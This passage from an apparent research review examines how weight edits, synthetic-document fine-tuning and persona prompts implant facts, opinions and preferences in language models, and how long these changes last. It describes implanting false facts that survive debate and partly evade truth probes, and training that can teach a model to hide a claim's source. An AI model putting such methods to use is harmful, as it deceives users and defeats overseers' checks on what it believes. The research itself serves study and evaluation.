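To find the source of the old answer, the team used a variation on causal tracing. They ran each edited model with and without the opening text and copied hidden states from one run into the other. Copying an early-layer state at the last token of the subject made the new answer less probable. Copying a later-layer state at the last token of the prompt had a larger effect, making the old answer more probable than the new one. The opening text therefore seems to weaken the new fact in the early layers,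 while the old fact seems to enter in later ones.

The old answer enters through the attention layers, each of which consists of many parallel units called heads. Xie and colleagues translated each head's output into the words it made more likely, and found that a few heads in later layers strongly promoted the old answer. When they set the outputs of such heads to zero in the ROME-edited Llama, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and that of the new answer rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights gave similar results. ROME and MEMIT rewrite MLPs in earlier layers and leave these heads unchanged, which would explain why the old answer can resurface after a successful edit.

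The heads account for only part of the relapse, since the old answer stayed ahead even without them. Xie and colleagues conclude that the heads encode the original knowledge, but all three kinds of opening text mention the old answer, so a head could be copying it from there instead of retrieving it from the weights. An opening that hinted at the old answer without naming it would help to distinguish copying from retrieval.

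### Prompts, edits and 40,000 documents

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of ways to implant a claim. It measures "belief depth", meaning how similarly a model treats an implanted fact and facts it learned in ordinary training. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is about ten times the size of the models in most editing studies.

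They implanted 24 false facts of four kinds. Some were egregious, such as a law of gravity that weakens with the cube of distance. Others were subtle errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane. The rest were false accounts of events from before or after the end of the model's training data. For each fact, the team wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, then tried three methods:

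- Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), and the team used the most effective one.
- AlphaEdit changed the weights, after the team had broken the account into single-sentence claims.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning trained the model on 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

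Synthetic document fine-tuning is a much heavier intervention than a weight edit. The documents for one fact came to about 20 million tokens.

The researchers tested indirectly whether an implanted claim affected other tasks. For example, after implanting the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they had the model write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the claim through prompts or document training passed these tests for most facts, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed. An edited model might repeat one detail of the account but did not connect it with the others.

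The prompted model and the model trained on documents responded differently when challenged. One of the 24 false facts was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022, by 52% to 48%. Voters had rejected it. The researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model correctly answered that it had failed.

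A second model then argued against the false claim over several turns. The document-trained model kept defending it with details from the invented account, such as high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model eventually conceded that its narrative was "problematic", although it never stated the true result. Across the 24 facts, Slocum and colleagues found that document-trained models generally maintained the false claims under scrutiny and debate, while prompted models often abandoned them. The exceptions were mostly egregiously false claims. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it, so a model can hold a claim in one setting and reject it in another.

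Longer reasoning did not help models recover the truth. When a document-trained Qwen3-32B had up to about 1,200 tokens to think critically about each question, it switched sides partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

The third set of tests used truth probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states. Standard probes, trained on general knowledge, labelled most claims from both prompts and document training as true. They are therefore a poor guide to robustness, since the models abandoned the prompted claims under pressure. A stricter probe, trained on implanted facts as well as ordinary ones, identified most of the false facts in Llama 3.1 8B. However, it missed all the document-trained ones about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

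AlphaEdit's failure needs some qualification because the method links a short subject to a short object, and a story of several paragraphs does not fit that format well. Slocum and colleagues tried several rewordings of each claim without consistent gains, but a single short fact would have been a fairer test.

The small size of a weight edit is probably not the main obstacle. A rank-one LoRA also implanted facts strongly when it was trained on the documents ten times instead of once. The content of the documents seems to matter more. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them all paraphrases of one account, the model did about as well on direct questions and clearly worse on indirect ones. The model could learn to repeat a fact from paraphrases, but it had to see the fact in many different contexts to use it more widely.

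### Is the model only playing along?

A model that consistently played the part of someone who believes a claim would pass many of these tests. Slocum and colleagues tried to rule this out by instructing an unedited model to pretend that each false fact was true. The pretending model did well on simple questions, but it gave up the claim much more readily than the document-trained model when told to examine its own reasoning. It also dropped subtle falsehoods and false events far more often in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm.

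Training can also fail when the model is told to pretend. In one variant, the researchers trained a model on conversations whose system prompt described the facts as false and instructed the model to act as if they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer asserted the facts. But a warning at the top of each document that its contents were false had little effect, except on egregious claims. The researchers hypothesize that training changed the role the model was playing instead of its usual character, which fits the persona selection model.

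Even the document-trained models asserted the false fact much less often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. This is weak evidence that their belief was shallow, because an unedited model shown a search result with the false account abandoned the truth about as readily for most kinds of fact. Models defer to authoritative text in their context whether their prior answer came from an edit or from ordinary training. The same caution applies to the relapses Xie and colleagues reported, since some unedited models would presumably also change a correct answer after reading a wrong one several times.

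### Can a prompt do the work of training?

If prompts fail because the model treats their contents as something it has been told, training might teach it to treat them differently. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts and placed each document's fact in a marked section of the prompt. They then inserted facts that the model had never seen in training.

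Their "belief rate" counts only answers that rely on the false fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. The original Qwen3-8B scored 0.09 on simple questions because, although it often went along with the false fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86. On indirect questions about most kinds of fact, the trained model scored close to models that had each learned one fact from 10,000 documents.

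It did worse when a user pushed back by asking whether the model was sure and then citing authoritative sources against the claim. To pass this test, the model had to maintain the claim throughout. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt narrowed the gap but did not close it. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this training makes the belief rate harder to trust, because a model could learn to hide the source of a claim without treating the claim any differently.

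They therefore looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's middle layers while it processed answers based on the inserted fact. These words appeared strongly in the original model, but in the trained model they appeared no more than they did for true facts. The comparison is slightly uneven because the original model rarely wrote answers that assumed the false fact, so the researchers had it process the trained model's text. The strong result in the original model may partly reflect that it was processing sentences it would not have written.

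In this result, the prompt's effect depended on the weights. Qwen3-8B reported what it had read in an ordinary prompt, and it asserted the same words as its own view only after its weights were changed. A persona prompt that states an opinion has the same limitation as the ordinary prompt, at least in models of this size, because the model has not been trained to treat the persona's views as its own.

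### What carries over to opinions?

None of these experiments changed a model's own view on a question of value. Slocum and colleagues say they did not test normative beliefs, and Sutradhar and Roger also worked with facts. Applying the results to opinions therefore requires some inference, and testing opinions requires different tests.

| Test | For the false baking temperature | For support for a sugar tax |
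|---|---|---|
| Use in other tasks | A recipe page sets the oven to 450°F | A plan to reduce childhood diabetes proposes the tax without prompting |
| Objection | The model still recommends 450°F | The model answers the point that the tax hits the poor hardest |
| Internal states | A truth probe labels the claim as true | No established equivalent |

Truth probes have no obvious use here, because "sugar taxes are a good idea" is not true or false in the way that a claim about a baking temperature is. Researchers could look for a difference between positions the model endorses and positions it only describes, but they would first need a set of opinions that the model reliably holds. Röttger and colleagues and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues both found that models' answers can shift with wording and format, which suggests that this set might be small for some models.

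An opinion should be easier than a false fact to support with reasons. The edited models in Cao and colleagues' study invented evidence about Harris because the real evidence pointed the other way. A model edited to favour sugar taxes can use real arguments from its training, so Mistral's tendency to contradict itself may be less of a problem. But the model also learned the opposing arguments, and there is no reason to expect an edit to one sentence to change how it weighs them.

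Results on plausibility support the same conclusion. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the probability that the unedited model gave to a false answer explained around 60% of the variation in how well document training implanted it, on most measures. Few people would call either side of the sugar-tax debate egregious, and training text contains plenty of both, so an opinion should be about as easy to implant as a plausible false event. But a new opinion often has to override mainly a habit of not taking sides, like that of GPT Chat Latest in the Swedish study, and developers train that habit directly. None of these studies measured whether the habit is as easy to override as a model's weak knowledge of a news story.

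Objections are the hardest test to interpret. A model that abandons a true fact because a user insists has made a mistake, but one that softens its support for a sugar tax after hearing a good argument about poverty may be responding as a thoughtful person would. A model that never changes its position may have learned only to repeat a sentence. A fair test would use the same arguments against the edited opinion and against opinions the model already had, much as Slocum and colleagues compared edited and unedited models in the search test. It would also separate objections that contain a reason from mere insistence. By that standard, Llama's collapse after two objections still counts against the edits, because the user offered nothing new.

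How a change spreads to other topics may be the most useful sign of whether a model holds an opinion. Zhang and colleagues' models, fine-tuned to lean right on one topic, also shifted on others, so they had learned more than a set of answers. ROME's edits to politicians spread widely too, but for a mechanical reason, since the issues shared only the name in front of them. An edit in favour of a sugar tax could also move the model towards an alcohol tax, which has the same health rationale, but leave its view of the minimum wage unchanged. That would be better evidence that the model holds the opinion than any number of correct answers about sugar.

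## How narrow is an opinion edit?

An edit that changed the answer to only one question would leave the model contradicting itself. Suppose a model opposes a carbon tax and an edit makes it support one. The model should then oppose a bill to repeal the tax, but its view of the minimum wage should stay the same. The table sorts some related questions by whether their answers should change.

| Question after the edit | Wanted result | Reason |
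|---|---|---|
| "Should parliament repeal the carbon tax?" | Changes to no | Nobody can consistently support both the tax and its repeal |
| "Is a price on carbon emissions a good idea?" | Changes to yes | It is the same policy under another name |
| "Should petrol duty go up?" | Unclear | It depends on why the model supports the tax |
| "What do oil companies think of carbon taxes?" | Stays the same | It concerns someone else's view |
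| "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" | Stays the same | The carbon tax gives no reason to change it |

It is difficult to say whether an edit that makes a model support a carbon tax should also make it support higher petrol duty. Someone who supports a carbon tax to cut emissions has a reason to support higher petrol duty, while someone who wants the revenue to replace income tax may not. Most weight edits change the model's answer without specifying a reason for it, so they leave open which related opinions should also change.

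Surveys of real people are only a partial guide to which answers an edit should change. Opinions often cluster by party, so supporters of a carbon tax may also tend to favour gun control, although neither view implies the other. A model could learn this pattern from its training text, so that editing one answer also changes the other. The result would resemble a real voter's opinions, but the change in the gun-control answer would still be spillover for someone who wanted to change only the carbon-tax answer.

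### Ripple effects in edited facts

Researchers first distinguished wanted consequences from spillover when editing facts. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called the further changes that a new fact implies "ripple effects". If an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, that person's siblings should now include Prince, but Prince's mother should stay the same. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six tests of this kind. They scored only successful edits, and only on questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

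The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-2 XL on four of the tests.

| Test | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | The new sibling's own siblings include Prince | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Facts about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
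| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother (should not change) | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

All three methods often failed to change answers that should have changed, and they disrupted most of the answers that should have stayed the same. They did much better when a question used another name for the subject, with at least 86.8% of answers correct in every setting. Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 failures after ROME edits in each of three models. The model kept its old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, it wrote something wrong or irrelevant, or treated the answer as unknown.

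These models are outdated, and ROME's scores rose with model size. Researchers have also tried to produce the desired consequences directly. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites one such method, ChainEdit, which spreads an edit through chains of logical rules. Such rules would help with only some opinions. Support for a carbon tax implies opposition to its repeal, but no rule connects it to a particular view on petrol duty.

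### Spillover through a shared key

The way ROME works probably explains the low scores for other facts about the same subject. Its key at a subject's name does not depend on the words after it, so "What is Donald Trump's opinion on higher taxes?" and "What is Donald Trump's opinion on gun ownership?" share one key. An edit meant for the tax question therefore affects both questions equally at the name, and only later steps in the network can limit its effect on the gun question.

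Common locality tests can miss this problem because their prompts are about other subjects, which have different keys. On GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit lowered Meng and colleagues' locality score for similar subjects by less than three points, but only 37.6% of other facts about the same subject were preserved in Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits test. Some of this gap comes from differences in scoring, since Meng and colleagues compared the probabilities of two answers and Cohen and colleagues checked generated text. A shared key at the subject's name cannot be the only cause, because MEND does not use such a key and did no better.

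*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) explains ripple effects more broadly, attributing them mainly to correlations in the model's latent space, where its hidden states lie. Two topics can be close together in this space even if people see no connection between them, and identical keys would be the extreme case.

The best evidence on opinions comes from Cao and colleagues, whose ROME edits damaged a politician's other positions more than they damaged other politicians' positions on the same issue. A shared key would explain this, but that is an inference, because they do not state which tokens ROME used as the subject.

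Two other results fit this explanation. First, FT-M, which fine-tuned the same layer without a key at the name, did not produce the same gap. In Mistral, it scored 0.14 for the same politician and 0.16 for others, while ROME's two scores were far apart. Second, adding evidence to the ROME edit raised the score for other politicians to 1.41, close to the unedited 1.46, but the score for the same politician reached only 0.22, because a better target can improve what the model writes but cannot separate issues that share a key.

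An editor could test the explanation by putting the issue before the name in both the edit and the test questions. The key at "Trump" would then differ between taxes and guns, so less of the change should reach Trump's other positions.

Other opinion studies chose subjects that carry different risks. Hwang and colleagues mostly used "I", which can appear in a statement about anything. In *PERSONAEDIT*, Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash select a phrase from each survey question and told it to avoid pronouns such as "I" and "you". It might select "local community" from a question about crime, with the key at "community". That phrase is more specific than "I", but it could also occur in a question about schools or housing. Topic labels did not reliably predict where these edits spread, since editing answers on one topic made other answers on the same topic worse for four of ten users.

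### Training on one topic moves others

Fine-tuning a model on one topic can shift its opinions on others, and a shared key does not explain this spread. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 left- or right-leaning answers about one of six topics, after removing questions that also touched on the other five. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1). Both models also moved in the trained direction on most of the other topics.

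A small training set could be enough to shift opinions on other topics. Training on 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality moved Llama-2-7B's score on immigration from roughly neutral to about −0.7. The same number of right-leaning answers hardly moved it. However, the prompt for generating answers called for a distinct political ideology, which probably made the shifts larger than an ordinary user would have seen.

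Later studies found similar effects in newer models. Zhang and colleagues reduced the spread by freezing neurons that all six topics shared, but the benefit varied by topic. In Llama-3.1-8B, the spread from training on crime fell from 0.85 to 0.43, while the spread from training on science fell only from 0.55 to 0.51.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) asked whether training data without obviously political or harmful content could have the same effect. They built on research into emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Their main training sets contained 200 questions about economics, with answers in dry academic prose that leaned left or right. One right-leaning answer argued for taxing consumption instead of capital income.

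They measured the spread by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original on the same prompt:

Δ = s̄(fine-tuned) − s̄(original)

Here s̄ is the average political lean that a judge model assigns to repeated answers. Δ is negative for a move to the right and positive for a move to the left. The table gives the average for GPT-4.1 over political topics outside the training data.

| Training data | Examples | Average shift |
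|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.14 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.13 |
| Workplace guidance focused on diversity and inclusion | 50 | +0.15 |

The economics training also affected answers about everyday matters such as holidays and food, but hardly affected control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The effect was smaller in Gemma-3 12B, at −0.04 and +0.09 for the two economics sets. The effect was also small on OpinionQA's multiple-choice questions, where GPT-4.1's partisan score went from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-leaning training and to +0.07 after left-leaning training.

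Averages can hide large changes on particular questions. Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each. The judge rated none of the original model's answers as extreme, compared with 28% of the answers from the model trained on right-leaning economics. When the researchers rewrote the same training answers in ChatGPT's usual tone, the figure fell to 2%, so the style of the training data mattered as well as its claims. Graham and colleagues suggest that the model partly infers what sort of speaker would write such answers and applies that identity elsewhere, which fits the persona selection model.

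Some of the spread may have little to do with political views. The models trained on right-leaning answers also preferred turning right over left and stirring clockwise over counterclockwise.

A shift on a distant topic can also be noise. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name favourite teams from coastal US states and another to name teams from the South. The first was expected to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both copies changed their political answers, but mostly in similar ways. For example, both often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0 out of 9, while the original model rated it at 5.

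The models' explanations were often incoherent or contradictory. After rating its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, the Southern model sometimes replied that it had meant 9. Terry suggests that the models may simply have started stating opinions, or become less coherent. Graham and colleagues' results are better evidence of a political shift because opposite training data moved the model in opposite directions.

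### Would a single edit spread in the same way?

A single weight edit probably spreads ideology to other topics less than fine-tuning on hundreds of answers that share a viewpoint. During fine-tuning, the model can make all of those answers more probable at once by adopting the viewpoint. A ROME edit usually contains one subject and a short target, which the model can learn to produce without adopting a wider viewpoint.

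Which layer is edited may also matter. Zhang and colleagues found that the neurons most strongly linked to political stance were mainly in the top layers of their four models. Cao and colleagues applied ROME at layer 5, near the bottom. An edit there does not change the weights of the top-layer neurons, but it can affect their activity by changing the hidden states that reach them.

A small edit can still have broad effects. Slocum and colleagues implanted facts deeply with only a rank-one LoRA when they trained it on enough varied documents. Many small edits that favour the same viewpoint could also come to resemble a fine-tuning set. In *PERSONAEDIT*, for instance, Huang and colleagues inserted up to 200 answers from one person. Even a single edit may affect more than its target. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, one moral edit could change answers about other situations.

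A direct test would be to edit one copy of a model to support a carbon tax and another to oppose it, then compare their answers on petrol duty, immigration and the minimum wage. If the copies moved in opposite directions on immigration, that would suggest ideological spillover. If they moved in the same direction, as Terry's models did, general disruption would be the more likely explanation.

### What general benchmarks miss

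Many editing studies check for side effects with standard tests of language, knowledge or reasoning. Cao and colleagues' results show that these tests can be misleading. The table compares the unedited Llama-3.1-8B with versions that had a false political stance and supporting evidence edited in. The first three rows are averages over three edits for each method.

| Test | Unedited | ROME | FT-M |
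|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 74.6% | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| School mathematics | 84.0% | 84.0% | 82.7% |
| Checking factual claims | 57.4% | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| The politician's other positions (0 to 2) | 1.73 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Scores in the first three rows barely changed after the edits. The shift rule explains why this can happen after a ROME edit. A mathematics problem does not mention the politician, so its keys probably overlap little with the edited key. Even the fact-checking test used a sample of 500 claims, few of which would concern the politician. Stable scores on these tests are evidence that an edit has not broken the model, but they provide little evidence about its effect on neighbouring opinions.

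An average over several benchmarks can be even less informative. Huang and colleagues made 200 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-3.1-8B for each user and reported an average score across six tests of 62.85% before editing and 62.88% after. But the score on judging whether sentences are grammatical rose from 69.4% to 78.3%, while the score on recognising paraphrases fell from 69.8% to 64.4%. The average also didn't reflect an intended effect of the edits, which raised accuracy in predicting the users' answers to other survey questions from 33% to about 44%.

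Fine-tuning can produce the same pattern. Graham and colleagues' fine-tuned models, except one trained on pseudoscience, scored within one percentage point of the original on school mathematics, even when their political answers had changed. A useful locality test therefore needs questions on the edited subject, related policies, politically associated topics and clearly unrelated matters.

### Persona prompts and topic limits

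By the same standard, most persona prompts are broad. If a company tells a model to answer as a climate activist so that it will support a carbon tax, any change in its views on policing or housing is spillover, even if the change fits the persona.

A single personal detail can affect how a model responds on political topics. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) reports that ChatGPT's pattern of refusals for self-described fans of the Dallas Cowboys, an American football team with one of the most conservative fanbases, was much like its pattern for users who said they were conservative. The detail described the user, not the model, and that version of ChatGPT is now outdated. But Törnberg and Schimmel found that one sentence about a user's politics could still shift answers across a wide range of issues in models such as GPT-5.

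Prompting with examples on one topic can have a narrower effect than fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues put five questions and answers from a training set into GPT-4.1's system prompt and presented them as examples of how the model had answered before and should answer now. On new economics questions, this produced most of the shift that fine-tuning had caused. On other topics, the right-leaning examples produced little of the fine-tuning shift, and the left-leaning examples also had less effect than fine-tuning. The prompt contained five examples and the training set contained 200, so the number of examples could also explain the difference.

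The researchers also tried describing a persona directly, such as an economist who emphasises market efficiency. This strongly changed the tone of the answers but changed their ideology less coherently. A persona prompt can also overshoot the effect of fine-tuning. In a test based on a model fine-tuned to claim that it was conscious, the behaviours under study appeared at an average rate of 31.5% after fine-tuning, 27.4% with examples in the prompt, and 82.3% with a persona prompt.

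An editor could instead state the limit in the prompt: "Support a carbon tax when asked about it, and answer everything else as you normally would." The closest evidence on such prompts comes from changing facts rather than opinions. Cohen and colleagues compared ROME with a prompt that began "Imagine that" and gave only the new fact. With the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, other facts about randomly chosen subjects stayed the same in 69.6% of cases with the prompt and 38.9% with ROME. For well-known subjects, the figures were 78.0% and 20.6%. The prompt disrupted fewer of the answers that should have stayed the same than ROME did, but it still disrupted between a fifth and a third of them.

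Adding examples of what should not change would probably help, as worked examples did for facts in Youssef and colleagues' tests. For a carbon tax, the most useful examples would be closely related topics such as petrol duty, so whoever edits the model would have to decide what it should say about them.

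## How long does each kind of change last?

Both weight edits and persona prompts can stop affecting a model's answers before anyone removes them. A prompt may lose its effect while it is still in the model's context, and an edit may last through ten turns of small talk but fail after a single objection. Later edits and further training can also weaken an edit, even when they concern something else.

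### Ten turns about something else

*Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* makes the most direct comparison over a conversation. Huang and colleagues tested whether models kept taking account of a user's preferences about things such as food and hobbies, not opinions. They used open models with about 7 to 8 billion weights, including Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. To edit in a peanut allergy, for example, they used "restaurants" as the subject and "peanut-free" as the target.

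The prompted models received the preference, then up to ten turns of unrelated chat from real conversations, then a request, such as one for Thai restaurants. The edited models received the same chat and request without a statement of the preference. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply showed awareness of the preference. The share of replies that did stayed high through all ten turns for the edited models, but fell below 20% by the eighth turn for the prompted models.

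This is partly because an edited model does not depend on earlier text for the preference. The same altered weights process the question at turn ten as at turn one. The preceding chat can still change the key computed at the subject, but ROME averages the key over several different preceding texts, which should make the edit less sensitive to the chat.

The comparison favours editing in two ways. The judge gave credit for showing awareness of the preference, so a reply could mention the allergy, recommend an unsuitable restaurant and still count as a success. The prompting baseline also stated the preference only once. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that prompting is easier to deploy and may already do well in short conversations.

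An edit can also last but work for only a narrow range of questions. The team built a second test from more than 1,000 user preferences, with direct questions ("What's my hobby?") and indirect ones ("What should I do this weekend?"). ROME did well on direct questions but poorly on rephrased and indirect ones, while FT-M generalised better. Editing in several synonyms for the subject and the target improved the results, and most of the gain came from the first three.

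### Is the preference lost or just unused?

The conversations came from an adapted version of PrefEval, a benchmark for testing prompted preferences introduced in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025). PrefEval has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, and expresses each preference in three ways. A generic answer to the question would probably violate the preference. For instance, one user dislikes jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. Unlike Huang and colleagues' awareness measure, PrefEval counts a reply as wrong if it acknowledges the preference and then contradicts it.

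For most of the models tested, accuracy was below 10% after ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens. The table shows results for three models, all now outdated, on questions about restaurants to visit while travelling. The reminder was a one-sentence instruction, added just before the answer, to consider the user's earlier preference.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
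|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

At ten turns, a one-sentence reminder that did not restate the preference raised Gemini's accuracy from 7% to 91%, so the model could clearly still retrieve the preference but had mostly failed to use it. Multiple-choice results also suggest this. Without a reminder, and with about 3,000 tokens between the preference and the question, six other models chose the matching option out of four 42% to 74% of the time. At 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, the reminder no longer helped Claude or Gemini, so they could probably no longer retrieve the preference. The reminder still worked for o1-preview, which reasons before it answers.

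These results make the gap that Huang and colleagues found harder to interpret. A single reminder might have closed much of it, although their models were smaller than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Fine-tuning can also make a prompt's effect last longer. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 80% of PrefEval's topics and tested it on the rest. It followed preferences on the new topics better than the original model did with any of the prompting or retrieval methods. The training conversations had at most ten turns between the preference and the question, but the training also helped in conversations of 70 turns. The fine-tuned model paid more attention to the part of the conversation containing the preference. Here the weight change taught the model to use whatever preference was in its context, without storing any particular one.

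### Do newer models still forget?

Long contexts still weaken prompted preferences in newer models. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with conversation histories of 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. In the length tests, users revealed their preferences only through experiences they described over several sessions. The models' replies matched these preferences less well as the history grew. Moving the unrelated chat to the end of a 142,000-token history made the match even worse, so the distance between the preference and the question mattered as well as the total length.

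The decline was steepest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, partly because the other models made little use of the preferences even in short histories. At 142,000 tokens, a reminder helped the two GPT-5 models about as much as more elaborate methods did. At 247,000 tokens, searching the history for the five most relevant turns and putting them in the prompt worked best.

When an application lists preferences at the start of the context, current models may have the opposite problem. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, a list of 16 remembered preferences. Each model then answered the same request in two situations, one where a preference should guide the answer and one where it should not. One to six rounds of other conversation separated the situation from the request.

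The models used the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of the scored pairs, but both answers suited their situations in only 3.6% to 18.3%. In one case, the user drank only hand-poured coffee but had just enough credit for coffee from a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and buy coffee at another shop later. The benchmark's gaps are short, so its results do not contradict those for long histories. They show that a prompt can remain effective and still cause spillover.

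Models can also keep using a user's old preference after it has changed. *HorizonBench* (2026) simulates six months of conversation in which a user mentions a life event that changes a preference but never states the new preference. All 25 models tested chose the old preference more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers, and the best model answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. A preference edited into the weights would presumably also stay out of date until someone edited it again, because nothing the user says changes the weights.

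### Persona drift

A user's preference is a single fact for the model to apply, while a persona prompt has to shape every reply. Researchers call the prompt's gradual loss of influence persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an early result from 2024, in which two copies of LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other and drifted significantly within eight rounds. One proposed cause is that the persona prompt receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows.

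Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested much longer conversations in *Persistent Personas?*. They gave seven models, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the personas of eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. The models' style, consistency and knowledge of the character all declined. Their scores on a personality questionnaire moved from the character's towards those of the same model with no persona. No conversation filled more than about three-quarters of a model's context window, so the persona prompt was still in context.

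The decline was greater when users asked for things like recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character about itself, probably because interview questions work as reminders of the persona. A model given a persona that supports a sugar tax might keep that opinion longer in a debate about public health than in a long session of cooking advice. Few users would reach the later rounds, however, since the test conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats.

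Drift also occurs in current models, and sooner. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them the student's. Four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54 after every fourth turn.

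The table compares a control group with three ways of reinforcing the persona. The first two acted at three fixed points. The third acted only when the ratings had moved too far from their starting level. It used a separate model to write an instruction about the behaviours that had changed. The last column shows how much each method slowed the decline once it could take effect.

| Reinforcement | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
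|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona prompt repeated | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Instruction about what had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Even with the best method, ratings ended well below their starting level, mostly because they fell sharply before the first intervention. Repeating the prompt also helped only briefly. Ratings rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals in which the model received the full persona prompt again and fell by an average of 5.2 points over the others, although those include the steep early decline. The instruction about what had changed may have worked best because it identified what to correct or because it contained new text each time, but the experiment did not separate these explanations.

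A model's spontaneous behaviour in casual conversation is a harder test of whether an opinion has lasted than its answer to a direct question. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave stable answers consistent with their persona when asked directly, even as their spontaneous behaviour drifted. A prompted model might thus still answer yes to "Should the government tax sugary drinks?" after 28 turns but no longer suggest the tax in a plan to reduce childhood diabetes, a change that the direct question alone would miss.

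A model's default character can drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the hidden states of three models through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed close to their default Assistant character when they helped with coding and writing, but moved away from it in conversations about users' emotional problems or the nature of AI. An edited model could presumably also drift, but none of these studies tested whether an edited opinion would last through that drift.

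### A user who argues back

Unrelated conversation only distracts a model, while an objection gives it a reason to change its answer. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) faced this problem when they built a writing assistant with a fixed opinion. In their experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that argued it was good, others from a version that argued it was bad, and a control group wrote without help. The assistant's opinion affected both what people wrote and their answers in a later survey.

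The researchers first put a hidden instruction before the participant's text, asking the model to explain why social media was good (or bad) for society. This worked until a participant argued strongly for the other side, when the model's suggestions began to agree with the participant. The researchers therefore inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, and kept doing so as the participant wrote. They also tried fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models did not consistently produce the intended opinion.

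GPT-3 is long obsolete, and its task made agreement especially likely because it was continuing the participant's own essay. After several sentences arguing one side, the continuation will probably stay on that side. A chatbot replies in a separate turn and can disagree more naturally. But the remedy resembles what worked in the newer studies, which was to put the instruction close to where the model writes its next words.

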